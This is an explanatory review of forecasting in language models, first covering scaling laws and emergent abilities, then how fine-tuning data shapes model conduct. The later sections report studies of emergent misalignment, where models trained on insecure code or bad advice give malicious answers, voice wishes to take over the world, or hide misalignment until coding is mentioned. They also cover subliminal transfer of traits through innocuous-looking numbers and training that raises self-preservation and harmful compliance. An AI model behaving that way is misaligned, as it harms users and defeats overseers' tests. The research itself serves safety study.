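Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and reach losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.25. If the gain keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the loss will be 2.125 at 1,000 units and about 2.06 at 10,000, and it will never fall below 2. Researchers call a curve like this a scaling law.

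Small errors grow when the curve is extended. If the third run had reached 2.27, the second gain would have been 0.23 and the forecast for 10,000 units would have been 2.12. An error of 0.02 in one small run would have shifted the forecast by 0.05.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that gave developers the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula separates the effects of model size and data:

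L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It plays the same role as the entropy of 0.898 in the example with "mat", "floor" and "chair".
- N is the number of parameters, and A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only that many.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having only that much data.

The other letters are constants that researchers choose to fit the small runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. Their fit, which leaves out five outliers, is

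L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The size term is 482.01/5,915, or 0.082, and the data term is 2085.43/27,740, or 0.075. The formula therefore gives a loss of 1.974.

Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the formula also shows how best to spend a fixed budget. The four models in this table would all need the same computation:

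| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.182 | 0.032 | 2.031 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.104 | 0.058 | 1.979 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 0.064 | 0.097 | 1.978 |

The loss hardly changes near the best split between parameters and tokens, which is one reason developers can train smaller models for longer. It also falls slowly as the budget grows. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which together take a hundred times the computation, would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.886.

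Hoffmann and colleagues had published different constants. Their fitting program averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. They also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed the problem partly because the published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the study's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. The corrected constants also give about 20.

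The mistake matters for forecasts. Even without the rounding, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.806 for the model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data, while the corrected constants give 1.886. The 0.08 difference is nearly as large as the entire reduction in loss that the corrected formula predicts from the extra computation.

### How well the forecasts hold

The formula works best for runs similar to those it was fitted to. The five outliers had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar amounts of computation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which refits the same data, also excludes the runs with the fewest tokens, on the grounds that a model has to train for a while before its loss follows a power law.

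*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times as large in the tests furthest beyond the fitted runs as they were within the range of those runs. On one large collection, the newer formula roughly halved the errors within the range, but far outside it the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. When both formulas were fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the same runs, the newer one did much better far outside the range, with an error of 1.57 against the Chinchilla formula's 9.82. Which formula to trust therefore depends a good deal on which small runs a developer can afford.

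A forecast also assumes that the large run will follow the same recipe as the small ones, but recipes change quickly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the newer designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. A curve fitted to the 2019 recipe would have been badly wrong about a 2025 model with the same budget.

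Small runs can also mislead developers about which changes are worth making. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little at small scale but a lot at large scale. In an example with made-up numbers, dividing a model into experts saves about 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations and three quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who tested this change only on small models might reject it.

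### Why a predictable loss doesn't give predictable skills

Many tasks require a whole sequence of tokens to be right, like the 50-token solution in the earlier example. If errors are independent, the chance of success rises steeply with the accuracy per token:

| Accuracy per token | Loss on the right token | Ten-token answer | Fifty-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
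| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The loss column is calculated by setting the model's probability for the right token equal to its accuracy. Between the third row and the last, the loss falls by 0.04, while the models go from rarely to usually getting fifty-token answers right. Someone who tested the models only on whole answers would see almost no improvement for a long time and then a steep rise.

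A skill may also affect too few tokens to noticeably change the average loss. If one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by about 0.0002. No forecast of the overall loss is accurate enough to show a change that small.

In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation model to explain why the total loss still falls so smoothly. It treats a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, which training adds abruptly, one at a time, starting with those the text requires most often. Suppose the kth skill on the list matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k², and that missing a skill always adds the same amount to the loss on the tokens that need it. Once the model has the first 10 skills, the extra loss from all the missing ones is proportional to 1/11² + 1/12² + …, which is about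 0.095. With 100 skills it is 0.010, and with 1,000 it is 0.001. Having ten times as many skills always cuts the extra loss to about a tenth, so a thousand sudden gains add up to a smooth power law. For a curve as shallow as Chinchilla's size term, the shares would have to fall more slowly, roughly as 1/k¹·³⁵.

If this is right, a forecaster could use the loss curve to estimate how many skills a larger model will gain, but would need a list of skills in the order models learn them to predict which ones. Frequency alone probably doesn't determine that order, because with induction heads the reliability of a repeated pattern mattered more than how often it occurred.

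### Do skills really appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than random guessing until they passed a certain size, and then did much better. They called these emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the answers. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer makes steady progress on each token look like a sudden rise, as in the table above. They expected progress to look smooth with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer.

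This is clearly part of the explanation, but later work found jumps that remained when the measure changed. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models by probability on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA, and still found that results stayed flat up to a threshold. The paper cites two other studies with similar findings.

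This can happen when a model learns what an answer looks like before it learns which answer is right. Suppose the correct option and three wrong ones each have a probability of 0.02, and training raises all four to 0.20. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 1.6, but the model still has no more than a 25% chance of choosing correctly.

Even where the measure creates the jump, forecasting remains difficult in practice. Users care about the all-or-nothing score because a program with one wrong token may not run. A developer can forecast the smooth measure and convert it to that score, but the conversion magnifies errors. In the table, forecasting a per-token accuracy of 0.95 when the true value is 0.99 would put success on fifty-token answers at 8% instead of 61%.

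*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) argues that some jumps reflect a skill that forms only with certain random seeds. If each run either has the skill or lacks it, and it forms in 10% of small runs and 90% of large ones, the average over many runs rises smoothly with size. But a researcher who trains one model per size will see a jump at a more or less arbitrary point. Most published comparisons across sizes have only one run per size, though the PolyPythias runs are an exception.

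How often simple trends hold on real benchmarks matters more to a forecaster. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found a close fit to a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues found a way to forecast some of these thresholds while every available model still does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning models on a task moves the threshold so that weaker models begin to succeed, and using more examples moves it further. Researchers can therefore measure the threshold with different amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolate to where it would lie with almost none.

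They describe a model's score on the task as

score = base + slope × max(T − L, 0),

where L is the model's pretraining loss and T is the threshold. While L is above T, the score stays at its base level. Below T, it rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T = C + k × (log n)ᵃ.

The constants C, k and a have to be fitted for each task. Snell and colleagues call the second formula an emergence law.

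Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is 1 and the threshold is at a loss of 2.10 with 4,000 examples and 2.00 with 400. Each tenfold reduction in examples then lowers the threshold by 0.10. A prompt with four examples and no fine-tuning corresponds to n = 4, which puts the threshold at 1.80. With only that prompt, models should fail if their loss is above 1.80 and begin to succeed below it.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. This model did no better than guessing on MMLU or CommonsenseQA and scored below 3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared the forecasts with checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. Using several checkpoints from one training run worked as well as training separate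 models, because models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores.

To see how early a forecast was possible, the researchers repeated the fit without the best checkpoints. On MMLU, the forecast still worked when the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much computation as the best model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast at a smaller multiple narrowly failed.

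A fourfold increase in computation is modest. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast results across a thousandfold increase, though for tasks on which small models already do better than guessing. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody could check the forecast. Their tolerance of 0.1 is also generous, since by the same conversion an error of that size would correspond to roughly a threefold difference in model size.

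The method is more useful for choosing data. OpenLLaMA has two versions trained on different corpora, and the law correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints that the second version would pass the MMLU threshold at a higher loss than the first. But the forecaster must already have a test for the skill and examples to train on, so the method can't predict abilities nobody has thought of. It also may not work for agents that have to combine many skills. Nobody yet knows whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a skill or brings out one that was already there.

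### Early-warning signals inside the model

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that a skill is about to form. The network that learned modular addition is encouraging because its circuit grew steadily long before its test results improved. But Nanda and colleagues could measure that growth only because they had already analysed the finished network and knew which circuit to look for. Barez and colleagues find that researchers likewise identified nearly all the early-warning signals in the literature after the skills had formed.

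A signal found in hindsight may not be useful as a warning, because a researcher with enough quantities to choose from can always find some that changed before the skill appeared. To test whether one of them is a good predictor, researchers have to fix a prediction rule in advance, apply it to new runs, and count the false alarms in runs where the skill never forms.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an earlier change in the circuit to forecast when induction heads will form in each training run, and gives a range of uncertainty with each forecast. To measure false alarms, the researchers trained models that could not develop the heads because the necessary data had been removed or the architecture altered. The forecasts also passed a preregistered test on new models. Of the signals the researchers compared, only the one from the circuit itself gave an early warning.

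It is the best evidence so far that such forecasts are possible, but induction heads are probably the easiest case, because they form in almost every language model and researchers have known for years which parts make them up. Researchers have no known circuit to watch for a skill that no model has yet shown.

### Loss and computation as guides to ability

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

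These differences look small because the loss is an average per token. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 makes a typical passage of 100 tokens e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as probable. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. It expects further major abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. It also doesn't know how low the loss can go.

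Losses are harder still to compare between companies, because the loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, a model that splits it into 120 tokens and predicts the passage equally well has an average loss of 0.75. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft could give a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text. Mowshowitz also points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training.

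Anthropic's chief science officer makes the same point in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese news site IT Home gives some of the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit). The capability score in this table is an index that Anthropic uses internally:

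| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Snell and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities therefore holds only for models trained similarly after that point.

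The amount of training computation is an even rougher guide. It determines the loss fairly well for one recipe, but the same amount can give different results depending on the data, design and later training. According to IT Home, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

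Several of those Claude models were among the most capable of their time. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, though he still regards computation as an important basis for AI development, IT Home reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ operations). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, and McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do.

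## Forecasting conduct in situations the data did not cover

Loss and computation help developers forecast what a model will be able to do, but not how it will behave. The simplest way to forecast behaviour is to read the training data and expect the model to behave like the examples in it. In 2025 researchers found that this can fail badly, even for a fine-tuning dataset small enough for one person to read. They have since tried to explain the failures and to find better ways to predict how a dataset will affect a model.

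### Insecure code and malicious answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also showed what they called emergent misalignment: it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

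*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that comparison copies trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not show the effect. Training on flawed code is therefore not enough to cause it. The context also matters. In the harmful dataset, the assistant gave flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, whichever subject the answers covered, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money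 by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking data by eye, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Fine-tuning might have copied traces of malice from the model that wrote the bad answers, but reinforcement learning gave o3-mini no written answers to copy, because the grader returned only a score.

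The size of the effect varies widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it with GPT-4o and measured increases of 13.4 percentage points on a general alignment test, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and 23.1 on a test of deception. It also cites an earlier experiment in which insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, an open model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on a mix of ordinary chat data and bad advice. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

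Mixing in harmless data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on standard questions after training on such mixtures, even when much of the data was insecure code. But they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's message) mentioned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations would have missed these answers.

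Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most published misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. They tested 8 open models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

Claims that the misalignment can be reversed need the same caution. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with 35 training updates, each on four good answers. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an equally fast recovery in its own models came largely from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

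### A preference passed on through numbers

Insecure code at least looks flawed. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, the data looks completely harmless. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, through its instructions or by training.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
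3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on these responses.
4. They ask the student questions related to the trait.

A student model often acquires its teacher's preference for an animal, even after researchers filter any mention of that animal out of the training data. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this happened when the two models had the same starting parameters, but not when they started from different random values.

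The earlier model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Context B, written (1, 0), stands for the question about a favourite animal, and context A, written (1, 1), stands for the number sequences. Teacher and student both start with weights of (0, 0). One training step on B changes the teacher's weights to (0.5, 0). This raises its sums for both B and A from 0 to 0.5, because the two contexts share the first weight. The student then trains only on A until its sum for A reaches 0.5. Both of its weights rise to 0.25, so its sum for B rises to 0.25, half the teacher's increase, without any training on B.

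If the student instead starts at (0, 1), its sum for A is 1. To match the teacher's 0.5, both weights must fall by 0.25, which lowers its sum for B from 0 to −0.25. The student has moved away from the teacher's preference because most of the difference between the two models on A came from their starting values, not from the trait.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found that, in real models, a shared start greatly helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but isn't necessary. The study used Pythia models with 160 million parameters and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students named the teacher's preferred animal with a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among these was 35.3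 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting values and data order, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect. To spot the problem, a reader would have had to notice that some numbers were slightly too common and know that this would make the model more likely to say "elephant". In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the random numbers preserved only 5 to 36% of the effect, so the order of the numbers must have carried most of the signal.

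Developers often train a small model to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only the tokens it writes. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between models more consistently this way, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through text alone, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even where the text contains none. In a version of the method that uses only the teacher's most likely tokens, the effect shrank sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the loss.

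Like emergent misalignment, the effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. The title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains small added tables instead of all the parameters. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all of them.

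Reading a dataset can show what a model will learn to do in similar situations. The dataset's effect in other situations also depends on the parameters the model already has, as in the example with two weights. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary checks of the data would miss a subliminal signal. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that, before training, neither leading language models nor human annotators could reliably identify the signals behind unintended behaviour.

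### Does training select a character?

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training mainly selects and refines one such character, the assistant. They recommend predicting the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would answer the request that way, since training on the example should make the assistant more like that character.

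A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly a few examples could change the character. Suppose that the model starts out treating the assistant as almost certainly competent and honest, and then trains on flawed code that nobody requested. Multiplying each character's starting share by its chance of writing such code, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the new shares:

| Character | Starting share | Chance of writing flawed code | After one example | After two examples |
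|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98% | 1% | 57% | 3% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 30% | 26% | 42% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 60% | 17% | 55% |

If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it, so their shares don't change. Gradient descent doesn't do this calculation, but according to Marks and colleagues it has a similar effect. This would explain why training on insecure code does no broader harm when the user has requested it. Developers use this result in inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour doesn't spread.

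The account also covers a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. A character who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

Measurements inside models support the idea. Wang and colleagues used a feature-finding tool with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and artificially increased each one to test its effect. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments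 on four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by increasing single features. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes a competing explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues found evidence that this explanation is incomplete. They repeated the fine-tuning with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

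One can nearly always think of a character, after the event, who would have behaved as the model did, so the persona account needs to be judged on predictions made beforehand. The account also has trouble explaining subliminal learning, because a list of numbers provides little evidence about anyone's character, and it doesn't explain why shared starting values should matter. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers.

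### Drift

Some changes in behaviour after fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the content of the training data. In *Position* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on two harmless sets of preferences, one about aesthetics and one about scatological topics. They counted 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code.

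If almost any fine-tuning moves a model in the same direction, some of what researchers attribute to bad data is general drift. Drift can't explain everything, because fine-tuning on correct advice left GPT-4o aligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But researchers still need to compare a model fine-tuned on suspect data with one fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, and not only with the model before fine-tuning.

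### Which traits change together?

In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues tested these explanations side by side in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They measured spillover, the change in one trait caused by inducing another. ChatGPT's goblins were a mild example of spillover.

The 24 traits included cooperation, power-seeking, sycophancy, caring about animals and several ethical outlooks. The researchers induced each one in four ways:

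- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait.

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its pretrained version from before assistant training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They ran each combination of trait, method and model once, except where a method did not suit a model, for a total of 240 runs. They excluded the 24 runs in which the intended trait barely changed.

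A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for each trait. The researchers converted the scores to log-odds, so that changes near the ends of the scale count for more, and divided them by the standard deviation. For instance, an increase from 50 to 90 raises the log-odds by 2.15, which is 1.08 units if the standard deviation is 2. On this scale, a typical run changed the other traits by about a quarter as much as the one it targeted.

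The table shows how well different forecasts ranked the spillovers from fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift (the average effect of training the same model on other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reading the descriptions and test questions | about 0.35 |
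| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 |
| The reverse effect (how much inducing B changes A) | 0.18 |

Even the best forecast left about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.71²), and it requires doing the training on another model first. Using a system prompt as a guide takes much less computation, because it needs no training.

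In predicting drift, a forecaster who knew how the model usually changes but not which trait the developers had trained did as well as one who had tried the system prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was strongly back towards the pretrained version. The model became more likely to claim to be sentient, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Fine-tuning on almost anything may therefore undo part of the earlier assistant training.

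The persona account was partly right. Traits that go together in people tended to go together in the models, and three clusters of traits, similar in all three models, accounted for about half the variation. But a correlation of 0.32 leaves much unexplained. Claude forecast no better when the researchers told it to rely on the persona account than when it could use any approach.

### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

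Some of the largest spillovers went from harmless traits to harmful ones. These are averages for fine-tuning, and each effect was positive in all three models:

| Trained trait | Trait that also rose | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
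| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Some of these effects make sense in hindsight. For example, a cooperative assistant might cooperate with harmful requests too. But training on cooperation also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest.

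Spillover from one trait to another predicts spillover in the reverse direction much better for reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.56) than for fine-tuning (0.18). To find harmless traits that would raise spite if trained, for example, developers could train a test model to be spiteful and see which harmless traits rise with it. This method hardly works for fine-tuning.

The two methods also had different side effects when they targeted the same trait. The side effects of reinforcement learning were easiest to predict from those of reinforcement learning on other models (0.63). Hunter and colleagues see this difference as a problem for a strong version of the persona account, which does not explain why the method would matter.

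One possible reason is that fine-tuning also copies other habits of whoever wrote the example answers, while reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers from three other models. Its traits moved clearly towards those of two of these models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the correlation for the third, 0.38, was no better than chance.

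Each combination had only one run, so chance could account for part of any single figure, but it is less likely to explain effects that recurred in all three models. The example answers also never express just one trait. A cooperative answer may be more confident or less cautious than usual, and a model trained on it will learn those traits too.

### Forecasting a failure from a dataset

A developer about to fine-tune a model usually wants to know whether a particular dataset will cause a particular failure. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

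The test for each failure had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and the model answered every question 20 times. A failure counted as having emerged only if the misaligned option became significantly more common and the increase exceeded the model's usual drift after training on harmless data.

For the final test, they held back the five most capable models and nine datasets, so a forecaster had to predict how a stronger model would respond to new data. The failure appeared in 22% of the 426 test cases.

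The main score for forecasts was the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability of failure to a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read a description of the case and 100 training examples. Models that forecast their own behaviour scored 0.45.

Chen and colleagues' own forecaster scored 0.80. It combines four signals, all of which are available before the model trains on the dataset:

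- **Base rate:** how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs on other models and datasets.
- **Specific push:** how coherently the dataset encourages this failure. One language model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and another scores the report from 0 to 100.
- **Broad push:** the highest of these scores across all 16 failures. A dataset that strongly encourages any one failure often causes several.
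- **Starting tendency:** how often the model already picks the misaligned option.

The forecaster measures each signal in standard deviations from its average, multiplies it by a fitted weight and adds the results:

s = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × specific push + 2.40 × broad push − 0.19 × starting tendency.

The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts s into a probability. When all four signals are average, s is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If both measures of push are one standard deviation above average, s rises to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the probability is 71%.

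The two measures of push are so closely correlated (0.97) that the formula can't separate their effects. The negative weight on the specific push therefore doesn't mean that encouraging a failure makes it less likely. Removing the specific push from the formula left the score unchanged.

Much of the forecaster's success comes from using the base rate, or how common each failure is. The base rate alone scored 0.71, better than any language model given only the examples and the description of the case. Adding the starting tendency raised the score to 0.74, and adding the two measures based on reading the dataset raised it to 0.80. Given all four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.79, though its probabilities were less accurate. Three leading models that instead saw how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data scored 0.72 to 0.76. The language models therefore seem to have done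 poorly largely because they lacked such background information.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the filtered data generally became less misaligned than models trained on all of it, but removing the same number of examples at random sometimes worked equally well. In simulated open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, models trained on the filtered data did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

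A model that picks the misaligned option on a test may not behave that way in conversation, and a forecaster trained on test results can't show whether it will. The benchmark covers only failures that somebody has already named, and only fine-tuning on datasets of about 1,000 examples. Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that forecasts based on it would not transfer well to reinforcement learning.

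### Measuring values inside the model

Descriptions of traits seem to be a poor guide to which traits change together in training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in October in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four open models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured how each run changed the model's choices when two values conflicted.

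Spillover can be measured as the change in how often a model acts on one value after training on another, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If the rate rises from 60% to 70%, the score is 0.25, because the rise covers a quarter of the gap to 100%. If it falls from 60% to 45%, the score is −0.25, because the fall covers a quarter of the distance to zero.

Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity as it processed examples of each value predicted them better, with correlations of up to 0.45.

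A persona vector is one way to measure this activity. Researchers collect answers that express a trait and answers that express its opposite, run both sets through the model, and subtract the average internal numbers for the second set from those for the first. If the averages are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the honesty vector is (2, 0). Two traits are similar if their vectors point in similar directions. A trait with the vector (1, 1) would have a similarity of 0.71 to honesty, on a scale from −1 to 1.

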